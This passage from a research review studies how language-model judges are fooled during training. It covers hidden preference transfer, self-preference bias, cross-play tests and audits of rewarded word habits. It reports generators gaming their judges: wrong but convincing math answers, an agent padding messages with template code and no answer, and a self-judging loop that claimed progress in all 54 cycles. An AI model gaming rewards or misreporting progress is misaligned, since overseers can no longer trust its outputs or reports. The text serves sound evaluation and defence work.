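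Training changes a student's liking for animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge, so each run had a twin. The twin started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but its judge loved a different animal, for example the tiger. If *B* is the log-probability a student gives to "elephant" minus the log-probability it gives to "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about preferences, the transfer is

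$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\big]$$

where ΔB is the change over training. A positive *S* means that the students moved apart in the direction of their judges' tastes.

The experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two cells because fewer than half of the student's initial lists followed the rules. The other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs each. They established transfer in 17 cells at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. Another cell missed this threshold at 5.6%. Transfer was in the judge's direction in all 18 cells, six of which used lists containing only numbers.

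The effect was small, with an average *S* of 0.035 in these 18 cells. This changes the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If one student assigned "elephant" and "tiger" equal probability, its twin would assign them roughly 52% and 48%. The available runs could not detect transfer in the other 28 cells, but it may still have occurred there.

Some animal-related words also got past the filter. In one Qwen cell that paired the warbler with the slug, 13% to 18% of the early lists contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", and the judge that favoured slugs rewarded them. With this cell excluded, the result still held across the other 17.

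### The covariance that moves the student

The policy gradient shows how a score for a list of numbers can affect a preference for elephants. Let Â(*y*) be the score of list *y* after GRPO has standardised it within its group, and let *k*(*y*) measure how much an update that makes *y* more likely also raises *B*:

$$k(y) = \nabla_\theta B \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

To a first approximation, one step changes *B* by η Σ Â(*y*)*k*(*y*), where η is the learning rate. The two students start from the same weights and so have the same *k*. On average, the difference that opens between them in the first step is therefore

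$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(y_i)\,k(y_i) = \eta\, N\, \mathrm{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{A}_{\text{elephant}} - \hat{A}_{\text{tiger}}\big)$$

where *N* is the number of lists and σ is a standard deviation. Transfer follows the covariance between the judges' disagreement about a list and that list's effect on the preference.

Suppose the elephant judge favours lists with large numbers slightly more than the tiger judge does. If writing large numbers uses connections that also make "elephant" more likely than "tiger", the products *dk* are mostly positive and the students move apart. If it uses unrelated connections, the products cancel, even when the judges disagree strongly.

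Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail while the others succeed.

#### Emission

The judge's favorite animal must first affect its scores. The researchers compared how much judges disagreed when they loved different animals with how much they disagreed when they loved the same animal but differed in prompt wording or fine-tuning seed. Judges that loved different animals disagreed more in 45 of the 46 cells, by about 40% for invented words and 10% for numbers.

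The patterns behind these differences are mundane. Judges preferred invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, each animal shifted the judge's preference towards larger or smaller values. The shift was unrelated to the real animal's size, and ranking the twelve animals by it gave different orders in Llama and Qwen.

Calling this a judge's "preference" may be misleading. When the prompt said "You hate elephants" instead of "You love elephants", the leaning towards large or small numbers mostly stayed the same. When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one was liked and which disliked, emission dropped to a fifth or less. Much of the signal therefore comes from the animal's name appearing in the prompt rather than from the attitude towards it.

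#### Absorption

The lists the judge favours must also be ones that move this student's preference. Absorption is the correlation between *d* and *k*, measured on lists the student writes before training. For judges with a prompt, it predicted fairly well which animal pairs would transfer, with a correlation of 0.63 across 40 pairs. But high absorption was not enough to produce transfer, since the cell with the highest absorption, 0.42, had an *S* of only 0.007. For fine-tuned judges, absorption did not predict which animal pairs would transfer, but it helped explain differences between judges of the same animal.

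In one set of cells, the researchers trained students under eight judges that were fine-tuned for the same animal and differed only in their seeds. Transfer for the elephant and tiger ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, with *S* at 0.092 under one judge and −0.093 under another. Separately fine-tuned copies of the same model can thus attach the same taste to different lists. This resembles the arbitrariness of a convention, although these judges acquired their habits without a generator.

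#### Transfer and behaviour

After the first step, the students write different lists, and the relation between *d* and *k* changes as they learn. During training, a useful correlation appeared in some cells and reversed in others. These changes limit the theory's predictive power. In 57% of cells, a classifier based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established, whereas predicting "not established" every time would have been right in 61%.

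A shift in probabilities may also leave the student's answers unchanged. In one cell, the shift raised the probability of "Warbler" with a capital letter, the form in which the student usually names its favourite, and the student's choices changed by about one percentage point relative to its twin's. Another cell had about twice as much transfer but no change in choices, because the shift did not affect the capitalised form. The researchers sampled answers in twelve cells. The answers changed in only two, and neither change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

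The method also worked with less benign tastes. Some judges' prompts said that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, while their twins' prompts said polite, gentle or neutral. By the end of training, transfer was established in six of twelve cells, but in two of those six the student had moved against its judge. The harsh judge had the clearest effect. The Qwen student it trained became more likely to describe itself as harsh, though the choices implied by its answers shifted by less than one percentage point.

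### Removing the difference between the judges

To test whether the judges' disagreement causes the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and split the reward into two parts:

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Here *c* is the average of the two judges' scores, *s* is half the difference between the score from the student's own judge and the score from the other judge, and α sets how much of that difference remains. The reward is unchanged at α = 1, while at α = 0 both students train on the same reward.

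In the two cells tested, setting α to 0 lowered *S* from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004. The students still learned the format and moved about as far from their starting model as before. This confirms that the difference between the judges is responsible, but the result was almost certain in advance, because nothing systematic would drive apart two students with the same starting weights and the same reward. Doubling the difference could have been more informative, but the results were unclear. *S* rose to 0.118 in one cell and fell to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

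In another test, the researchers replaced each group's scores with fixed values that kept only their order, and transfer to the student was about the same. Rounding or rescaling the scores would therefore give little protection if it preserved the judge's ranking.

### Judges built on other models

The researchers then replaced only the judge. Llama judged Qwen's lists and Qwen judged Llama's, and larger judges with eight billion parameters scored lists in eight of the cells where transfer had been established. The second column of the table shows how closely each judge's animal-specific scores matched those of the student's own judge on the same lists.

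| Judge | Correlation with the student's own judge | Cells with established transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own model | 1 | 18 of 46 |
| Other family, similar size | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 of 46 |
| Same family, 8 billion parameters | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |
| Other family, 8 billion parameters | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |

Over all 46 cells, the average *S* was 0.016 with the student's own model as judge and 0.002 with the other family's model. The results for the larger judges are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked cells where transfer had already succeeded, and results selected for being strong tend to be weaker when repeated. Still, a related model did not clearly work as a substitute for the student's own.

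Kim and Choi attribute the failure to absorption because emission remained intact. The other family's judges showed their animal's influence in 45 of 46 cells, and their scores moved the students far from their starting points. But judges from the two families favoured different lists. Each tended to reward the lists that would shift the preference of a student built on its own model, and the two families' values of *k* had an average correlation of only 0.04. The Qwen judge's scores might have made another Qwen model prefer elephants, but they had little such effect on Llama.

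Spelling was the one part of the signal that could pass between families, because all the judges favoured invented words that resembled their animal's name. Among the ten Qwen cells with invented words, those with higher absorption under the Llama judge also had more transfer, although none was established on its own. There was no similar shared cue for numbers.

### An inherited association is not a convention

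The judge was fixed in these experiments, so it could not learn to reward a pattern in response to the student's writing, and the two could not develop a shared convention. The preference for elephants also did not increase the student's reward. It was a by-product of rewarding the student for lists of numbers, whereas a generator that adopts a convention gets a higher score for the pattern itself.

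An inherited association would also not count as a shared convention if judges from separate runs that started from the same weights rewarded it too. A developer who compared the judge only with a model from another family could miss this. The outside model would ignore the pattern, just as it would ignore a real convention, so the developer might conclude that the pair had invented it. The opposite mistake is also possible, because many errors do pass between families.

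Shared associations could still provide the small initial bonus that a convention grows from, but experiments with a fixed judge do not show whether further training would increase or remove that bonus.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge from the same origin may also favour the generator's answers as a whole. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a language model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Unlike subliminal learning, self-preference is a bias in judging and does not require training a student.

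A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore stresses separating bias from quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical questions by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how a panel of outside judges ranks the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, and judges favoured answers from their own model family about as strongly. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not have helped. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in judges of image descriptions.

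One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity, since a model usually finds its own text the most probable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own answers with other models' answers that the judge found about equally predictable. On programming problems the bias remained even among the most predictable answers, while on medical questions it nearly vanished. The bias was also stronger for answers the judge recognised as its own. Panickssery and colleagues similarly reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own writing favour it more.

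The judges in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* showed an extreme form of this preference for familiar text. Their scores depended little on the animal and correlated almost perfectly with the probability that the student's starting model gave to the list (0.98 for fine-tuned judges and 1.00 for prompted ones). The reward therefore pushed students towards their most typical lists. Comparing twins largely cancels this effect, which made it possible to measure the animal's much smaller influence.

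Leniency in self-assessment can come from missing information as well as from familiarity. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave a preliminary account of an agent that repeatedly revised its own work and judged the results. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of them brought none. A more careful judge, which read the full text and every change, also failed, as 44% of the cycles it accepted had made things worse. Neither could observe how the simulated users responded. On a task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the careful judge no longer accepted false progress. A judge of different origin would not have solved the problem on the first task, because it would have lacked the same information.

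## Testing a suspected convention with an independent verifier

Two measurements help distinguish a shared convention from the flaws that resemble it. Scoring a generator's answers with judges from other training runs shows whether the reward depends on the generator and its judge having trained together. Checking the same answers against an answer key shows whether they deserve the reward. Both are needed, because an outside judge can overrate the same bad answers, and an answer key doesn't show which judges would overrate them.

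### Pairing every generator with every judge

Cross-play starts with several training runs that differ only in their random seed, each producing a generator and a judge. With no further training, every judge then scores every generator's answers to the same questions. The table shows invented numbers for three runs on mathematics problems. Each entry is the share of one generator's answers that one judge accepts, and the last column is the share that matches the answer key.

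| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 85% | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| Generator 2 | 61% | 84% | 65% | 61% |
| Generator 3 | 60% | 64% | 89% | 59% |

On the diagonal, where each judge scores the generator it trained with, the average is 86%. The average of the other six entries is 63%. If *M_ij* is the share of generator *i*'s answers that judge *j* accepts, and there are *S* runs, the difference between these averages is

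$$G = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} M_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} M_{ij}$$

which is 23 percentage points here. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the same difference for agents that play cooperative games, where a large value indicates that they rely on conventions from their own training run.

Each generator and each judge has equal weight in both averages, so a skilled generator or a lenient judge raises both by the same amount. Comparing only two entries does not cancel these effects. For example, judge 3 accepts more of generator 1's answers than judge 2 does, but it is also more lenient towards generator 2 than judge 1 is, so the difference is weak evidence about generator 1.

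The answer key shows that only 60% of the answers are correct on average, so outside judges accept 3 percentage points too many and the generators' own judges accept 26 too many. If all nine entries had been close to 86%, *G* would have been near zero even though every judge was badly wrong. Cross-play alone can't detect a weakness that all the judges share.

A judge may also favour its partner because it trained on that generator's answers and can recognise correct solutions in an unusual notation that other judges reject. A researcher can check for this by calculating the matrix separately for correct and wrong answers. Suppose every judge in the example accepts all the correct answers. Out of 40 wrong answers, a generator's own judge then accepts 26 and an outside judge accepts 3, so the whole advantage comes from wrong answers. If it came from correct answers, the judge might just be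 better at recognising correct solutions in its partner's notation.

Cross-play shows that a pair has a private convention, but not what the convention is. A researcher who suspects the phrase "Checked step by step" can delete it from all the answers and recalculate the matrix. If the diagonal entries fall to the level of the others, the phrase caused the difference.

### Cross-play in the card game Hanabi

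The method comes from research on agents that must cooperate with strangers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) for Hanabi, a game in which players work together to lay down cards of each colour in the right order. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. The highest possible score is 25.

Hu and colleagues used an existing method to train 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents scored 23.97 on average with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners from other runs. They had learned private meanings for their hints. One agent hinted at a certain colour as a signal to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as a signal to play the second card.

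The remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. A rule such as "blue means play the card" then stops working, because one player's blue may be the other's red. The average score with partners from other training runs (the cross-play score) rose to 15.32, while the score with an agent's own partner stayed at 23.93. When agents were also trained to predict whether each card was playable, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07.

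The lever game described earlier comes from the same paper. Agents trained with Other-Play learn to pull the lever with a reward of 0.9, so they succeed with partners from other training runs.

Other-Play does not remove every convention. Treutlein and colleagues show that its objective can have several equally good solutions that don't work together, and suggest that this may explain the gap of about eight points that remained in Hanabi without the extra task. Conventions can also form among choices that are not interchangeable labels. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a broader set of changes that do not change the scores of good strategies. Written answers pose a similar difficulty, because "Checked step by step" and "Hence the result." could serve the same purpose for a judge without being interchangeable labels.

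Both Hanabi players want the same result, so a low score with a stranger is a failure. But an outside judge may be right to give a generator's answer a low score, so the test of a judge also needs an answer key.

### Whether different random seeds are enough

Training runs that differ only in their seeds may be too similar to reveal a convention. Wolski and colleagues tested this by training agents with Other-Play on Yokai, another cooperative game. They wrote 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as the network's initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. Eleven versions produced agents that played well enough to compare. Partners from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

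This supports using seeds alone, but only for one game and one method. Other-Play is also designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, so the agents had less to disagree about than an ordinary generator and judge might.

Testing an agent with others that differ only in their seeds can greatly overstate how well it will work with outsiders, as a result from Hanabi shows. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents, one trained with Other-Play and one without. The agent trained without it scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seeds, but 9.15 with people. The same people scored 15.75 with the Other-Play agent, so their limited skill explains only part of the drop.

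Using too few runs can also hide a convention. If a pair is equally likely to settle on either of two conventions, three runs will all settle on the same one a quarter of the time, and *G* will be zero. With eight runs, the chance is one in 128. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tended to form clusters, which a small number of seeds could miss. A researcher should therefore check the whole matrix for groups of runs that accept one another's answers.

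Judges that differ only in their seeds also share many ordinary errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two such judges from the same Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between their errors, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Shared errors raise the diagonal and the other entries alike, so only checking the answers themselves can reveal them.

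### A hidden answer check

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou used an independent verifier that compares each final answer with the correct one. No prompt contains the correct answer and the verifier's result never affects the reward, so training cannot adapt to the check. Any difference between the judge's verdict and the verifier's result is an error by the judge.

Let *a* be the generator's accuracy. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of correct answers it rejects. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is

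$$p = a\,(1 - \mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

Accepting wrong answers widens the gap and rejecting correct ones narrows it, so the two kinds of error can cancel. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has a gap of zero when half the answers are correct. Zhou therefore reports the false-positive rate as well as the gap.

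The judge can overstate the model's accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*, because it can do so only by accepting wrong answers, and 1 − *a* is the share of answers that are wrong. The limit is 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

#### A model that judges its own mathematics

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds.

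Before training, 20.9% of the model's answers were correct. It accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of the correct ones. The formula therefore gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 points. The gap was 73.5 points after the rise in acceptance described earlier, when accuracy was 20.2%. This was close to the limit of 79.1 points set by the initial accuracy.

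Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately left room for errors by telling the model to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy on a related set of problems started at 83.6%, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4. The large gap therefore shows what can happen when a model is often wrong, rather than what usually happens on GSM8K.

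If *a* is the model's current accuracy, the limit follows from the definitions and no experiment could contradict it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The limit could fail only if *a* is the model's accuracy before training and training made the model less accurate.

In the control run that rewarded exact matches, the gap changed by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three. The judge's reward, not DPO or the training problems, therefore caused the inflation.

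#### Which weights did the judging

The judge's bonus can count as a shared convention only if it arose in the training loop, so it matters whether the judge was changing too. The paper describes one model that writes answers, judges them and trains on the result, but it doesn't specify whether judging used the updated weights or the original ones.

Zhou froze the judge at its original weights and had it score wrong answers from before and after training. The frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on 128 problems, compared with a rise from 65.1% to 90.6% on the full test set in the main experiment. Changes in the answers can therefore explain almost all the increase, and there is no sign that the judge learned to reward something it had not rewarded before.

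### Errors that also fool other judges

Zhou then had other models score the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model accepted, for the training seed with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
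| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, the model fooled every judge more often, including those from other developers. Requiring three model families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. All three accepted 255 of the trained model's answers where at least one had rejected its earlier answer, and in 117 of these cases none had accepted the earlier answer.

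The rise was almost the same for the model itself as for Qwen3-8B, so there is little evidence of a code private to the self-judge. But Llama's rate rose by only nine points, even though it had more room to rise than any other judge's, so some of what the generator learned may work better on some models than on others.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. This also distinguishes them from surface patterns, such as the stock phrases that some judges accept in place of an answer.

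Together, these results suggest a weakness that the judges have in common rather than a convention between the generator and its judge, because such a convention would not have affected outside judges. The pair could also have had a small convention, since Zhou did not look for phrases that only the self-judge rewarded or swap judges between the three training seeds.

#### Selection without training

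Zhou also reproduced the effect without training, so no convention could have formed. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them, and Zhou selected the ones it scored highest. With one program per problem, the judge overstated the pass rate on unit tests by 20 points. Choosing among 16 increased the overstatement to 58.8 points, while the selected programs' true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

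#### Runs in which the judge was not fooled

With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the result depended on the seed. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it fell slightly, to 60% and 64%.

Outside judges give better evidence about a suspected convention than this variation between runs, which might suggest a convention because conventions also differ between runs. Zhou had Qwen3-4B score the answers from three of the runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% for two runs with inflated scores, and fell to 31% for one without. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to share the training judge's weakness, and the seed seems to have determined only whether the generator found it.

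Surface features of the answers, such as length, may have mattered more for Gemma. In its inflated runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%, whereas the Qwen model's successful wrong answers had become shorter. Cutting Gemma's answers to equal length and rescoring them would help show whether length itself raised their scores.

### Making the judge answer first

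The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems it had misjudged when it was not shown the generator's answer. Zhou therefore tried a rule that makes the judge write down its own answer first and accept the generator's only if the two match.

When told to solve the problem itself, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers the generator gave after training. When it had to write "My answer:" followed by a result before comparing answers, it accepted 1.2%, even though the generator's answer was still in the prompt. The rate was about the same when the generator's answer was hidden. A Llama judge accepted 3.5% when it had to answer first.

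The rule works because a wrong answer can now pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge reaches its result independently of the generator's, then

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

which is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above this limit, so the judge that had merely received the instruction was not working independently.

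The rule also prevented the inflation when Zhou used it as the reward. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the rule corrected the reward without improving the generator.

The remedy needs a final answer that can be compared, so it does not work for essays or advice. It also needs a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the overstatement from 37.8 to 22.7 points for a judge with eight billion parameters, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

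The judge's mistakes must also differ from the generator's. In the GSM8K experiment, the generator had to answer without reasoning and was right only a fifth of the time, which gave the judge a large advantage. If the same model wrote and checked answers under equal conditions, it would more often repeat its mistakes when checking.

### Why several judges may count as few

Where there is no answer key, developers often use a panel of judges and trust what most of them accept. How much this adds depends on whether they make different mistakes. The variance formula for the checks in *Sci-CoE* shows how to measure this. If *k* judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their verdicts varies as much as the average of

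$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

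All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone on 71.8%.

Part of the correlation arises because many items were ambiguous, so a judge could be marked "wrong" for giving a reasonable minority answer. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the dataset.

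#### Stronger judges and other families

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations among more accurate models.

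A panel can be accurate despite a low effective count. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six frontier and five smaller models. But the mixed panel had an effective count of 3.8 judges, because the frontier and smaller models made largely different mistakes, with an error correlation of only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore be useful as an independent verifier even if its verdicts are less reliable.

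Whether judges from different families are more independent depends on the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found stronger correlations between models from the same developer. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found only a small difference, and the three most correlated pairs came from different families. Even using a different kind of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and two judges of another type.

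If nine outside judges are not independent of one another, the fact that they all ignore a phrase is weaker evidence of a convention than it would be from nine independent judges. Their agreement that an answer is correct is also weak evidence that it is.

#### What agreement cannot reveal

No analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error they all make, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. A judge's score is the answer's true quality *q* plus an error *e*. For any amount *h*,

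$$q + e = (q + h) + (e - h)$$

so the same scores fit a better answer and a less generous judge. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. It may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. Their disagreement is zero in both cases.

If a researcher uses one stronger judge in place of the answer key, that judge's errors can look like a weakness shared by all the other judges. For example, if it rates an answer 3 points too low, the others all appear to rate it 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two quality checks with unrelated errors, ideally checks of different kinds, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge.

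### Reading the four results together

A researcher can diagnose a suspected feature by applying all four measurements to it. For the judges, the table records how much the score changes when an answer has the feature. For the verifier, it records whether the generator's answers are correct more often when they have the feature. "No change" means no change beyond measurement error.

Rescoring the answers with the judge's original weights shows whether the condition in the first row holds. The convincing wrong answers in Zhou's experiment fit the common-weakness row, although the experiment did not include judges from other runs.

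| Own judge | Judges from other runs | Judges from other families | Independent verifier | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | No change | No change | No change | Shared convention, if the bonus arose during training |
| Higher | Higher in some runs | No change | No change | Convention that several pairs reached separately, or an inherited bias that grew in some runs |
| Higher | Higher | No change | No change | Association inherited from the starting model, or a flaw in the training recipe |
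| Higher | Higher | Higher | No change | Common weakness |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Real improvement, perhaps with an undeserved bonus for the feature itself |
| Higher | No change | No change | Higher | Real improvement that only the generator's own judge has learned to recognise |
| No change | No change | No change | No change | Habit that earns no reward now, though it may have earned one earlier |

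## Searching for the words and styles that a judge rewards

The tests described so far require a suspected signal, such as the phrase "Checked step by step". The people who train a judge usually start without one, but they have thousands of scored answers in which some word, layout or tone may be earning undeserved reward. They can audit the judge in three steps: find candidates, confirm that the judge rewards them, and rank them by how likely the generator is to exploit them. This is easier for them than for outsiders because they have the judge's weights, its earlier checkpoints and a record of the answers it scored.

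### Comparing word counts

If a generator has picked up a verbal habit, its late answers use some words more often than its early answers did. If the judge rewards the habit, high-scored answers also use those words more often than low-scored ones. Raw frequencies are a poor guide, because a word that appears three times in one group and never in the other is infinitely more frequent there. Burt Monroe and colleagues published a remedy in 2008, the smoothed log-odds ratio, which *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses to compare two groups of texts:

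$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_1+\alpha}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha} - \log\frac{y_2+\alpha}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha}, \qquad z_w \approx \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1+\alpha}+\frac{1}{y_2+\alpha}}}$$

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the counts of word *w* in the two groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the groups' total word counts, α is a small number added to every count, and α₀ is α times the size of the vocabulary. Dividing δ by its approximate standard deviation gives the z-score, which is close to zero for words that occur too rarely to judge.

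Suppose the high-scored and the low-scored answers contain 50,000 words each, the vocabulary has 5,000 words, and α is 0.1. The counts below are invented.

| Word | High-scored answers | Low-scored answers | Log-odds δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checked | 120 | 40 | 1.10 | 6.0 |
| whence | 3 | 0 | 3.43 | 1.1 |

"Checked" is a better candidate than "whence", even though "whence" has the higher log-odds, because chance hardly ever produces a z-score of 6 but often produces one near 1.

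*X-Blocks* (2026) describes a variant in which the number added to each count depends on how common the word is in the whole collection. This steadies the estimates when words are rare or the groups differ in size. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) applied this variant to pairs of words as well as single words, as an auditor would need to do to find a phrase.

The groups should contain answers to the same prompts. Otherwise "triangle" may top the list just because the generator is good at geometry. Counting the answers that contain a word is also safer than counting its occurrences, since one answer can repeat a word many times.

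*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents* also computes z on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower value, so a word ranks highly only if it stands out on both. An auditor could similarly require a word to have become more common during training and to appear more often in high-scored answers. But this would miss the most successful habits, because once every answer contains a phrase, its presence no longer distinguishes high-scored answers from low-scored ones. Only the comparison with early answers can reveal it.

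### Two habits that developers traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one of its models' verbal habits to a reward. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in some responses asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

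Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained nearly 80 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

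Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the topic as an explanation. However, an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI doesn't report removing the goblin and rescoring the output, which would show whether the word itself raised the score.

OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to responses without it, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the words. A search of that data also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further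 tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI does not describe the reward as changing in response to the generator, so the goblins look more like the result of a flawed reward than a shared convention. They also show that removing the reward may not be enough to remove the habit. If a developer reuses a model's outputs as training data, the next model can learn the habit without being rewarded for it.

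*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that use simulated smartphone apps, reports a second, much more conspicuous habit. The benchmark's verifier checks items such as email addresses exactly and uses a language model to compare free text with the expected answer. When this verifier was used as a reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex template code on search tasks, where it only had to send the user an answer. The judge passed one message that contained a long chain of conditional statements and no answer.

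Anyone who read a few of these messages would have noticed the problem. The researchers added the same check on message style to every task and observed no further hacking. They had also tested the verifier on altered versions of correct action sequences, but they point out that such tests catch only behaviour that the designers anticipate.

### Style features with correctness held fixed

Word counts don't separate a phrase from the quality of the answers that contain it. An auditor who has an answer key can do this with a regression, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the score while the others stay fixed:

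$$R = \mu_x + b_0\,c + b_1 f_1 + \dots + b_K f_K + \varepsilon$$

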